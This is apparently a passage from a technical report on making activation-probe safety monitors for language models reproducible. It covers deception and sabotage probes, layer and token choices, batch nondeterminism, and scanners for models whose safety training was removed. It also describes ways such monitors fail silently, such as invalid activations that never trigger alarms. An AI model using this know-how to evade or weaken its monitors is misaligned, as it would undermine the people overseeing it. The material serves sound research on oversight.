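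Researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of system prompts, factual statements, layers and tokens. They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained, and repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
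| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on the range of options the team tried. The sets of statements were all short facts, while the system prompts covered everything from white lies to forgery. Seven of the 57 new prompt pairs were controls about behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking, and including them in the comparison would increase the share for system prompts. The 2.5% therefore shows only that swapping one list of short facts for another matters little, not that training data in general matter little.

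The prompts can still have a large effect. On a test in which models lie under pressure about facts they know, the default pair gave an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, and the best pair gave 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues picked that pair after seeing the test results, so 0.697 is optimistic. When they used separate validation data to choose one pair for all ten test datasets, the average AUROC rose only from 0.689 to 0.721. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the new pairs, and asking it again would probably produce different wording, so developers have to store the prompts as well as the instructions for generating them.

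Formatting can mislead a probe in a similar way. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes meant to distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts. At every layer examined, a probe trained on a single contrast classified more than 94% of real-use prompts written in a benchmark format as tests. When the training pairs were designed to separate format from context, the probe responded to context instead. A data release should therefore contain each example exactly as the model received it, including the template and the operator's instructions.

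### Text that the monitored model did not write

The researchers took the factual statements in the deception pairs from a list and inserted them as if Gemma had written them. Researchers call such training text off-policy. It is convenient because a well-trained model rarely writes harmful or deceptive text on its own. But a deployed detector usually has to classify text the model wrote itself, and the activations may differ. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, a 2025 paper by Kirch and colleagues, studies this question and is the source of the refusal dataset that Gao examined.

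Garg and colleagues tested the effect on S-Eval by training detectors for one model on responses written by another. They ran those responses through the monitored model to get its activations, then tested the detector on the monitored model's own responses. Their detector's F1, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of harmful cases caught, never fell by more than 0.054. Kelp's F1 fell much more in one case. On complete responses by Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.916 after training on Llama's own text, 0.779 after training on Qwen's, and 0.605 after training on text from InternLM3-8B, another open model.

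Borrowed text can therefore work well or badly, depending on the detector and the model that wrote the text. Part of Kelp's drop may come from the threshold, which stayed at 0.5 while the scores may have shifted. Either way, a release should name the model that wrote each response, with its version and sampling settings, so that users can see how much the training text differs from what their own model writes.

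### How many positive examples, and how much luck

Harmful examples are usually scarce, so Tyagi and Heimersheim studied probes trained on 1 to 10 of them. They compared balanced training sets with sets that also contained many harmless examples (1,750 for spam email and 340 for dishonest answers). Across ten random shuffles of the data, the extra harmless examples raised the average AUROC of the five best probe designs by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 harmful examples, the benefit almost disappeared. The extra harmless examples also didn't clearly help on spam text messages, which were absent from training. With 1 to 10 harmful examples, the share of these messages caught at an FPR of 1% fell by about 3 percentage points.

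These results don't give a minimum number of positive examples for other detectors. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge, and detecting a new kind of sabotage might require many more examples. Developers could publish results for increasing numbers of positive examples, so that users can see whether performance was still improving with the largest number.

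Synthetic examples can help up to a point. Tyagi and Heimersheim asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positive set this way raised the share of spam caught at a 1% FPR by about 10 percentage points, roughly as much as doubling the real data. Performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number, and some of the generated emails were very similar to each other. The paper gives the full prompt and the rules for rejecting duplicates, but its description of the procedure lists sets of two to five times the original size. The results go up to twenty times, so someone rebuilding the larger sets would have to look for the missing steps in the released code.

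Chance also affects the results, and the false-positive rate (FPR) can vary much more than AUROC. Garg and colleagues trained their detector for Qwen on S-Eval with three random seeds, which also changed the split between training and validation data. AUROC averaged 0.984 (standard deviation 0.001). FPR averaged 6.1% (standard deviation 2.8 percentage points), and the run in the main results table had an FPR of 8.8%. All three runs used the same codebook (the learned list of patterns) and training settings, so repeating the whole procedure could produce a wider spread.

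A single test dataset can exaggerate or hide such differences. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), one probe was tested on a different task from the one it was trained on. Across five seeds, its results had a standard deviation of 0.10 on one dataset, but 0.05 when averaged over three datasets. Natarajan and colleagues split each of their test datasets in half at random, chose the best of 16 probes on one half and checked it on the other. The chosen probe was also the best on the second half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance, but a different sample would still have changed the choice more than half of the time. Developers should report results for several seeds and splits, and state which run produced the published weights.

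### Checking the data with a word count

To check whether vocabulary alone separates the classes in a dataset, developers can fit a simple classifier using only word counts before training any probe. If this classifier performs almost as well as the probe, the probe may have learned little more than vocabulary.

One developer used this test on a dataset of 25 pairs of prompts for detecting models that misbehave rarely and deliberately. Half of the prompts led the model through a calculation to decide when to act. The word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.90 on the prompts alone, above the 0.75 limit that the developer had set in advance for rejecting the data. It could identify the label from words such as "divide", "hex" and "ascii". The probe had an AUROC of 0.94 overall, 0.97 on coding tasks and 0.83 on email tasks.

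The word count's score of 0.90 covers coding and email tasks together, so it can't be compared with the probe's 0.83 on email alone. The overall scores, 0.90 for the word count and 0.94 for the probe, are closer to a fair comparison, but the word count used the prompts while the probe used the model's output, and the two had different held-out data. The word-count test still showed that the prompts were badly confounded. To measure what a probe adds, developers should run both classifiers on the same cases with the same split.

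Gao compared an activation monitor with a classifier that used only features of the wording, on the high-stakes data of McKenzie and colleagues. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.945 and the text classifier 0.940. At the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, the monitor caught 50% of high-stakes cases and the text classifier 38%, though the monitor also raised more false alarms (1.0% against 0.3%). A text classifier can do well even when the data are sound, because requests about a medical emergency contain different words from requests about a recipe, so the developers have to look at which words matter. Users may still find other shortcuts after release, and these belong in the record of known failures.

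### When the data cannot be published

Training data may contain users' private messages or instructions for building weapons. Developers who withhold such data can still publish a substitute, but each kind of substitute leaves different questions unanswered.

| What developers provide | What outsiders can check | What they still can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the files and requests | Whether an exact copy of a request they already have was in the training set | Whether the labels are right, or whether paraphrases appear on both sides of the split |
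| Counts by label, source, language and length | Whether an important group is missing, such as harmless medical questions | Whether the counts are true, and whether wording gives away the labels within a group |
| A safe substitute dataset | Whether the code runs and produces the expected scores | How well the detector works on the real material |
| Access for an independent auditor | The auditor's published findings | Anything the auditor didn't test or wasn't allowed to publish |

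Hashes can reveal private data. Someone who suspects that a row contains only a phone number can hash every possible number until one matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but then only people with the key can search for overlaps. Substitute data that are easier to share may resemble the real problem less. Tyagi and Heimersheim used spam partly as a stand-in for rare misbehaviour by AI systems, and they warn that success on spam doesn't guarantee success on that misbehaviour.

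Combining hashes with auditor access gives stronger evidence than either alone. The developers publish the file hashes at release, and the auditor later recalculates them to check that the files haven't changed. The auditor can then read a random sample of the labels, search for paraphrases across the split and run the word-count test. But matching hashes don't prove that the developers trained the detector on those files. To check this, the auditor would have to retrain the detector and compare the scores, allowing for variation between seeds.

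## The base model and the configuration in which it runs

To retrain a probe, an auditor who has the right texts and labels must first convert each text into activations. These activations depend on the base model and the software that runs it. A name such as "Llama 3.1 8B" does not fully specify either, because it can refer to the pretrained model, the instruction-tuned model, or one of many compressed copies of both, and each can be run in many ways.

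| Part | What to record | How a difference changes the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Repository, exact revision, hash of every file | Different weights give different activations at every layer |
| Adapters (small sets of extra weights) | Revision, hash, strength, whether merged into the main weights | An adapter changes the layers it attaches to, while the hash of the base model's files stays the same |
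| Tokenizer | Revision, hash, rules for start markers, padding and truncation | The same text becomes different tokens, or the same tokens in different positions |
| Chat template | The full template and its options | It adds tokens around the request, which affect all later tokens |
| System prompt | Exact text, or a note that there is none | It affects every token after it |
| Quantization (storing weights with fewer bits) | Method, number of bits, settings | It rounds the weights |
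| Numerical precision | Number format of weights and calculations | It rounds every intermediate result |
| Inference library and hardware | Versions, GPU type and number, batch settings | They change the order of additions, and sometimes which numbers the probe receives |

Chat template options are easy to leave out of a release recipe. If a developer turns off the "thinking" mode of Qwen3-8B, the template inserts an empty thinking block before the answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) therefore treats the answer as starting after that block. A probe that averages over everything after the user's turn would include the block's tokens. Some templates also insert the current date, so the same request can produce slightly different activations on different days. Storing the complete text that the model received avoids both problems.

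Leaving out the template can have a larger effect. *As a Language Model* (2026), a study of how models talk about themselves, finds that applying the template acts like adding a fixed vector to the activations. If a template added the same vector v to every activation, the score of a linear probe with weights w would change by w·v for every request. With w·v = 0.8 and a threshold of 1.0, every request that scored between 0.2 and 1.0 without the template would raise an alarm with it. The AUROC would stay the same, so a user who checked only that number would miss the problem. Real templates don't shift all activations equally, so the ranking of requests would probably change too.

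*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that quantizing the base model did not reduce the performance of fixed probes nearly as much as fine-tuning the model on refusals did. Quantization can still change the behaviour that a detector has to judge. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites evidence that compression can make a model refuse either less or more often.

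Developers usually collect activations with a hook, code that copies a layer's output while the model runs. The inference library matters partly because it determines how that output is arranged. Hugging Face's library keeps a separate row of tokens for each request, whereas vLLM, a widely used serving library, puts the tokens from all requests in one long list. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) includes a vLLM hook that saves the last entry in this list. This is correct for the single prompt in the paper's example, but with several requests in the batch, the hook would save the output for the last token of only one of them.

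The example also generates only one token. If a user asked for 20, each new token would overwrite the saved activation, and the probe would score the end of the answer instead of the prompt. The user has to turn off an optimisation called CUDA graphs, because it stops hooks from running. Someone who forgot this could load a file left over from an earlier run and get a plausible score for the wrong request.

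### Why identical settings can give different numbers

Two runs with the same files and settings can still differ, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for language models, can only represent every second whole number. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258.

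Serving software processes requests that arrive together as a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. A user's activations therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines identifies this varying load as the main reason that language-model services give different answers to the same input. The post reports a test in which 1,000 runs of a large Qwen model on the same input produced 80 different answers, although the model always chose the token with the highest score. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) cite this result in *DiFR*, a paper on checking whether a provider runs the model it advertises.

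In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Alizishaan Khatri measured how much these differences affect probes. Khatri ran film reviews and text messages through Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, using batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and three number formats (float32, float16 and bfloat16). Activations were collected from four layers, at the last token of the prompt and at the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. Khatri then trained 768 probes to recognise positive reviews or spam, each on activations from one format at batch size 4, and tested each probe in every configuration that produced valid numbers.

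At the prompt, the configuration hardly affected accuracy, which never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons. Khatri also compared pairs of runs example by example to measure how often the same probe classified the same example differently.

| Token that the probe reads | Verdicts that changed | Where the generated text matched | Where it diverged | Change in accuracy (points) |
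|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

The rise from 0.076% of verdicts at the prompt to 2.8% at token 20 comes almost entirely from changes in the generated text. The model picks each token from many thousands, and the two best candidates often have nearly equal scores. If they score 14.02 and 14.01, a rounding difference of 0.02 can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, the two answers diverge, and by token 20 the probe may be reading different text.

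In bfloat16, changing only the batch size changed the first generated token in 2.1% of examples, and by token 20 the two runs' tokens differed in 25%. In float16, which stores three more bits of precision, these figures fell to 0.4% and 3.6%. In float32, no text diverged and none of 201,960 probe verdicts changed. In bfloat16, the batch-size change altered only 0.14% of the probe's verdicts at the prompt. A probe's two classes are usually far apart, so rounding errors that reverse a close choice between two words can leave its verdict unchanged.

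In these tasks, the correct label depends only on the prompt, so if two runs on the same prompt give different verdicts, one of them is wrong. But a detector that judges a model's answers should give different verdicts if the model produces dangerous instructions in one run and refuses in the other.

### Why accuracy hides changed verdicts

Accuracy measures how many verdicts are right but not which ones. If 14 of 1,000 verdicts change from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right, 27 verdicts have changed but accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. The changes at token 20 were similarly balanced, with 6,671 verdicts changing in one direction and 6,813 in the other. Accuracy moved by an average of 0.31 points, about a ninth of the share of verdicts that changed, and AUROC by at most 0.05 points.

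A company that wants to know how many alarms to expect can therefore rely on the overall figures. But a user whose request was refused, or an investigator examining a particular alarm, needs to know whether the detector would give the same verdict again. For this purpose, agreement between runs on each example, which Khatri recommends reporting, is the better measure.

High percentage agreement between two runs can hide disagreement about rare cases, just as it can between labellers. Developers should therefore also publish how many alarms occurred in both runs, how many only in the first, and how many only in the second.

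Khatri's figures may be too favourable for a safety detector in production. Servers often handle batches much larger than 16, and the models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters. Sentiment and spam are also easy tasks. A detector for subtle deception would probably have more cases close to its threshold, where a small rounding error can change the verdict. The verdict comparison covers only the final layer and probes trained in float32. Khatri trained each probe with one random seed, so did not measure how much retraining alone would change the results. The float32 runs of the two larger models also used a different GPU from the 16-bit runs, so comparisons between those formats mix the effect of the format with that of the GPU.

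### A configuration to refuse

One combination, Gemma-3-4B in float16, failed completely because some activations exceed 65,504, the largest number float16 can store. Every activation at three of the four layers became "not a number", a special value that marks an invalid result, and so did every score for the next token. Khatri excluded all results from this configuration.

This failure could go unnoticed in deployment. In most programming languages, checking whether "not a number" is above a threshold returns false, so a detector that relies on this check would never raise an alarm, and its false-positive rate would be zero. The detector's code should stop with an error if it receives an invalid activation or score, and the release should list Gemma-3-4B in float16 as unsupported. The earliest layer in the experiment still had finite activations, so checking only that layer would have missed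 the fault.

### Making runs repeatable

Developers can remove the effect of server load with batch-invariant inference, which computes exactly the same numbers for a request regardless of the other requests in its batch. *CoRun* (2026) distinguishes this from the weaker property of getting identical results at one fixed batch size. PyTorch's deterministic algorithms provide only the weaker property, and when Khatri used them, changing the batch size still changed the activations. Users can't tell which property they have from a configuration file that contains only "deterministic: true".

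According to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, users can turn on a batch-invariant mode with a single setting. The mode is still in beta and needs an NVIDIA GPU with compute capability 8.0 or higher. The list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 and Qwen3-8B but no Gemma model.

The main objection to requiring repeatable output is that it slows generation. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output forced the whole batch onto slower code and cut tokens per second by 56%. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the time per output token at 2.8 to 10.3 times the normal value in vLLM's repeatable-output mode, and 1.6 to 6.3 times in the equivalent mode of SGLang, another serving library.

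Two newer methods are much faster. Detent takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal, because it keeps most of the fast code and fixes the settings that the server would otherwise choose according to the batch. Its guarantee holds only while those settings stay the same, so they belong in the release record. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch instead, which added 5.4 to 6.9% to response times in tests with batches of four. *LLM-42*, which appeared in January, suggests that the slowdown may explain why repeatable inference is largely confined to debugging and verification. If the newer results hold up in production, speed will be a much weaker reason to limit it to those uses.

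An auditor can check a past alarm without the whole service being batch-invariant if the operator keeps the exact tokens of the exchange. The auditor can then run them through the model again in a single pass. Khatri suggests this as one option for probes that read generated text. It prevents the text from diverging, though small rounding differences can remain. Xin and colleagues explain that a model groups its additions differently when it processes 150 tokens at once than when it processes 100 and then generates 50. If these differences are about as small as those in Khatri's experiment, they should rarely change a verdict unless the score is close to the threshold.

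### Checking an installation with reference inputs

Reference inputs test the whole configuration at once. If developers store the expected result at several stages, a mismatch also helps to locate the fault. They should store:

- the complete text after the template, and the token numbers, which have to match exactly
- some activations from each layer that the probe reads, with a tolerance
- the raw score, with a tolerance
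- the verdict

If a user's tokens differ, the places to check are the template, system prompt and tokenizer. If the tokens match but the activations are far off, the likely causes are the wrong weights, an adapter, the number format or a faulty hook. If only the score is wrong, the fault is in the scaling, the probe's weights or the pooling.

The raw score is better for checking an installation than the value after the sigmoid, which barely changes at the extremes. A faulty installation that turns a raw score of 8 into 6 changes the sigmoid value only from 0.9997 to 0.9975, so a tolerance of 0.01 would hide the error. For detectors that read a model's answers, each reference input should also include a fixed answer. If the user's model generates the answer instead, the text may differ, and then the scores won't match even when the installation is correct.

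To set the tolerance, developers can run the reference inputs many times at different batch sizes. Suppose one input has an expected raw score of 1.50 and scores between 1.47 and 1.53 across these runs. With a tolerance of 0.05, a new installation that gives 1.46 would pass, and one that gives 1.10 because its system prompt is missing would fail.

Developers could also set one tolerance for all supported configurations, similar to the method of Karvonen and colleagues, who pool results from every configuration they consider acceptable and flag only what falls outside the pooled range. But pooling can hide small faults. For one Qwen model, differences between two types of GPU made it harder to detect a slightly wrong sampling temperature. Setting a separate tolerance for each configuration takes more work but catches more faults.

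### Has someone altered the base model?

Someone may deliberately remove a model's safety training and publish the result under a familiar name. Comparing the file hashes with those of the original reveals any change. But legitimate quantization or conversion to another file format also changes the hashes, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

Messenger built the Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS) for such cases. It uses 16 pairs of similar prompts for each of three concepts. One pair has a prompt about building an explosive device at home and another about building a birdhouse at home. For each concept, AMS averages the activations for each side of the pairs, draws a line through the two averages, and measures how far apart the two groups lie along it, in standard deviations. A separation above 3.5 passes, and one below 2 suggests that the model has no safety training. An optional second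 check compares the line's direction with that of the corresponding line in a trusted copy of the model.

Messenger tested the first check on 14 models, setting the thresholds for each from the other 13. The check classified 10 correctly (71%), but with so few models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 45% to 88%. Two of the four errors are debatable. For example, AMS flagged an official Mistral model that complied with 95% of harmful requests, so the error may be in the model's label. The other two errors are serious because AMS passed models whose makers had removed the refusals and which complied with nearly every harmful request.

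The measurements are also imprecise. Messenger resampled the 16 pairs to estimate the uncertainty, and the median 95% interval was 3.4 standard deviations wide, almost as large as the passing threshold. Of the 42 intervals, 26 included that threshold. A different set of prompts could therefore change the result for many models.

The published numbers don't clearly support Messenger's claim that the second check catches one of the two missed models, an altered Gemma 2 9B. To pass the check, a model needs a similarity of at least 0.8 between the two directions and a change in separation of less than 20%. The altered Gemma passes at the layer with the best separation in the original model, where the similarity is 0.83 and the separation changes by about 15%. It fails only at some other layers, where the similarity falls as low as 0.70. Neither check catches the second model, an altered Llama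 3.1 8B called DarkIdol, because its activations still separate harmful from harmless prompts.

AMS is less sensitive to quantization. Storing Llama 3.1 8B in 4 bits reduced the separation for harmful content only slightly, from 5.67 to 5.42. But AMS computes a new direction for each model it scans, so this result doesn't show that a fixed probe would keep working. Given the missed models and the wide intervals, a pass from AMS is weak evidence that a base model is intact. Matching hashes are far stronger evidence when the files are available.

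If another company runs the model and returns only text, the user can't hash the files or scan the activations. The same model can also behave differently from one provider to another. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some providers' versions were only 61 to 72% similar to a reference version in how they used tools. Their own test uses a trusted copy of the model to predict each token of the provider's answer, with the same random seed. If the provider is honest, more than 98% of tokens match. The test distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Because it requires a trusted copy, outsiders can use it on open models but not on closed ones such as Gemini or Claude.

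## Which layers and token positions the detector reads

An auditor who runs the right base model in the right configuration still has to find the activations that the probe reads. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so a 500-token request produces 16,000 activations, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. The probe will run on any of them without an error.

### What "layer 20" can mean

Each layer is a block of calculations that takes in one vector per token and adds something to each vector. "Layer 20" may mean the 20th block or, if the developers count from zero, the 21st. It may also mean the vector that enters or leaves that block. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes another numbering, in which the library returns a list called hidden_states that starts with the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first block.

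| Meaning of "layer 20" | Where to capture it | Entry in hidden_states, counted from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 20th block, output | Output of layers[19] | 20 |
| Block number 20 counted from zero, output | Output of layers[20] | 21 |
| Block number 20 counted from zero, input | Input of layers[20] | 20 |
| 20th entry in the list, with the embeddings as the first | Output of layers[18] | 19 |
| Block number 20 counted from zero, after its first normalization | Output of layers[20].input_layernorm | None |

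Normalization rescales a vector before the block uses it. A common type divides the vector by the root mean square of its numbers and then multiplies each number by a learned weight. If all the weights are 1, the activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.85, 1.13). A probe that adds the two numbers and subtracts 10 gives −3 and 4 before normalization, but about −8 for both afterwards.

Sorting layer names alphabetically can also put layers in the wrong order, because "layers.10" comes before "layers.2". *The Reference Matters* (2026), a study that predicts properties of neural networks from their weights, points out that Heo and colleagues numbered layers in the repository's alphabetical order rather than the order in which the network runs them. In a 32-layer model sorted this way, entry 20 (counted from zero) is layer 27.

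Neighbouring layers often have similar activations, because each block only adds to its input. An error of one layer may therefore lower accuracy only slightly, and users may blame their own data. A record can prevent it by giving:

- the module, such as model.layers.19 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with blocks counted from zero
- the point of capture, such as the block's output before the next normalization
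- the tensor's shape, such as (requests, tokens, 4096)
- the matching entry in hidden_states, here 20

### Four layer policies

Some developers fix one layer in advance, as Gao did for AgentDojo. Others run a sweep, training a probe on each candidate layer and keeping the best. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, swept all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three behaviours. For each behaviour, they chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC in five-fold cross-validation on the training data. This gave layer 12 for deception, 20 for high-stakes requests and 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

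For deception, layers 12 and 13 both had an AUROC of 1.000, so the choice between them depended on the tie-breaking rule. Bajwa and Poesio ran the sweep with only one simple type of probe and then used the selected layers for their other types, which they acknowledge favours the simple one. A sweep with another type might select different layers.

A third policy is to read a fixed set of depths. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes for lies and sabotage on six layers, at 0.3, 0.42, 0.55, 0.67, 0.8 and 0.9 of the model's depth, rounded to the nearest layer. In a 32-layer model, multiplying by 32 gives layers 10, 13, 18, 21, 26 and 29, but a programmer who counts layers from 0 to 31 and multiplies by 31 gets 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, so developers should publish the layer numbers as well as the fractions.

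A probe can also read all layers, as Anthropic's does. This avoids choosing between layers, but their order still matters when the probe joins their activations into one vector. If a user joins them in a different order, the vector will have the right length but its values will be in the wrong positions.

| Policy | What to record |
|---|---|
| One layer fixed in advance | The reason, the date, and any earlier results that the developers had seen |
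| Best layer in a sweep | The candidates, the type of probe, the metric, the data and folds, the rule for ties, and the score of every candidate |
| Fixed set of depths | The fractions, the rounding rule, the resulting layers, and any rule for dropping a layer |
| All layers | The number of layers, their order, and whether they include the embeddings |

### How a sweep inflates the reported score

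The earlier example, in which choosing the highest-scoring of 32 equally good layers on the test data added about 0.06 to its AUROC, assumed that the layers' errors were independent. The inflation comes from errors that differ between layers, because choosing the highest score favors layers whose scores were raised by chance. Errors that all layers share don't add to it, because unusually easy test cases raise every layer's score and unusually hard ones lower every score just as often.

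Let s be the standard error of one layer's AUROC and ρ the correlation between the layers' errors. The part of the error that differs between layers has a standard deviation of s√(1 − ρ). The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring layer's AUROC is too high by about 2.07 × s√(1 − ρ). With 100 cases of each kind, s is about 0.031. If ρ is 0.9, the excess is 2.07 × 0.031 × 0.316, or about 0.02.

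| Test cases | Inflation if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful, 20 harmless | 0.147 | 0.104 | 0.046 |
| 100 harmful, 100 harmless | 0.065 | 0.046 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 harmful, 1,000 harmless | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The inflation is smaller if one layer is clearly better than the rest, because that layer would usually be chosen anyway. The inflation is larger if the developers also try several pooling rules on the same test data.

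Measured inflation falls within a similar range. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compares the best of twelve layers on the test data with layers chosen on other data, and finds accuracy differences of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the model's output only because the researchers had chosen it on the test data. The first study is the better guide for language-model probes, but even a difference of 0.019 could reverse the ranking of two detectors with similar accuracy.

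*Why2Speak* (2026) uses nested cross-validation to avoid scoring a probe on the data used to choose its layer. The developers set aside one part of the data, choose the layer by cross-validation on the rest, score the probe on the part they set aside, and repeat this for each part. The chosen layer may differ between rounds, so the average score describes the selection procedure and not one particular probe. The record needs to include the layer chosen in every round and the layer used in the released probe.

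Choosing a layer on separate data doesn't help much if that data has too few harmful cases. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call tools, the validation data for one Qwen model contained only two unsafe actions, both from the same family of scenarios. The selection metric was balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on unsafe responses and its accuracy on all others, so classifying one unsafe action differently changed it by 25 percentage points. *PRISM* warns that its confidence intervals don't account for picking the best of many layers.

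### A sweep grouped by software project

In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained probes on five open models to recognise insecure Python functions. Wiryadi compared layers, four pooling rules and three strengths of regularization (a penalty on large weights), and kept the combination with the highest AUROC in five-fold cross-validation. Wiryadi put all functions from the same software project in one fold, because otherwise the search could select a layer that encodes a project's coding style. The paper specifies that activations were captured at the input of `layers[L].input_layernorm`, so its layer 11 is the output of the block numbered 10.

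| Model | Chosen layer | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC on held-out projects | Insecure version scores higher, new flaw types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 11 | 0.841 | 0.846 | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 21 | 0.838 | 0.821 | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 7 | 0.831 | 0.844 | 60.8% |
| Devstral-Small | 21 | 0.846 | 0.771 | 66.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 17 | 0.846 | 0.787 | 63.4% |

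The cross-validation score is the highest of many, so it tends to be too high. AUROC was 0.027 lower on average on the 152 held-out functions, which played no part in the choice. The gap was 0.075 for Devstral, but the standard error is about 0.04 with so few functions, so some of that gap may be chance.

The last column gives the share of 147 real vulnerabilities, all of types absent from training, for which the probe scored the insecure function above its repaired version. Guessing would give 50%. Devstral did worst on the held-out projects and best on these vulnerabilities, although the confidence intervals overlap. A good score in the sweep is therefore weak evidence that a layer will work well on new kinds of flaws.

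Wiryadi's selection method is sound, but the paper reports only the winning combinations. If the sweep covered all 32 layers of Llama, it compared 32 × 4 × 3 = 384 combinations. Without the other 383 scores, readers can't tell whether layer 17 was clearly the best or one of many near ties.

### When early layers do too well

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained probes on every layer of four Gemma 3 models. A system prompt told the model either to answer honestly or to give a false answer, and the probes read the last token of the answer. In all four models, AUROC passed 0.98 within the first 15 to 20% of layers. Kumar suspected that the probes in these early layers were detecting the system prompt rather than deception, and excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best layer.

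Kumar also estimated the best layer without the exclusion, by resampling the data many times.

| Model | Layers | Chosen layer, first 30% excluded | Best layer, none excluded | 95% interval for the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 8 | 13 | 7–25 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 33 | 6 | 1–32 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 23 | 31 | 18–47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 27 | 26 | 9–61 |

The intervals are so wide because all layers beyond 30% of the depth perform almost equally well, with AUROCs above 0.996. The exclusion can therefore have a large effect on which layer is chosen. In the 1B model, the chosen layer is the first that the rule allows. In the 4B model, someone who repeated the sweep without the rule could easily choose layer 6 instead of 33 and conclude that the published layer was a mistake.

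The exclusion probably didn't remove the confound. Between 29 and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct, because the model had failed to lie. At the chosen layers of the 4B and 27B models, the probes separated these failed lies from honest answers as well as they separated real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. The probes therefore seem to detect the instruction to deceive, as Kumar acknowledges. Later layers can carry information about the system prompt too. The record should contain the exclusion, the reason for it and the scores of the excluded layers, so that readers can judge whether the exclusion solved the problem.

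The best layer for a probe is sometimes an early one, so a fixed rule against early layers can exclude it. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) examines probes for social bias in two small models, GPT-2 Small and BERT, and finds that layer 1 or 2 works best in five of eight combinations. The evidence of bias was largely in the words themselves, which early layers represent well.

Exceptions to the layer-selection rule for individual probes also belong in the record. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight older probes on Llama 3.3 70B, choosing for each the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC. This rule would have chosen layers 4 and 5 for two probes, so the team instead chose layers 22 and 36 based on results on a separate role-play dataset. They disclose the exception and report the early-layer results. The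 exception favoured these two probes, which still did badly, so it doesn't weaken the paper's conclusion that many existing lie detectors are unreliable.

Kumar's tests of writing style show that an incomplete record makes results hard to explain. When the models answered in styles such as that of a pirate or a robot, the 27B probe, which wasn't trained on those styles, had an average AUROC over eight styles of 0.485 in one experiment and about 0.92 in another. Kumar attributes the difference to a change from layer 27 to layer 34. But the 4B probe's average also rose, from 0.759 to about 0.91, and Kumar's explanation mentions no change of layer for that model, so something else probably differed too. The discrepancy matters because the larger model looks more fragile than the smaller one only in the first experiment.

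### Which tokens the probe reads

A probe that reads the last prompt token can raise an alarm before the model writes anything. In a chat template, this token usually belongs to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, not to the user's last word.

Probes described as reading "every token" often skip some. For their high-stakes data, Bajwa and Poesio excluded template tokens because these made up 53% of a training example and were the same for both classes. For deception, they read only the model's reply because the system prompt contained the word "honest" or "deceptive". In their example, this left 7 of 56 tokens. A release therefore has to include the mask, the rule that determines which tokens the probe reads.

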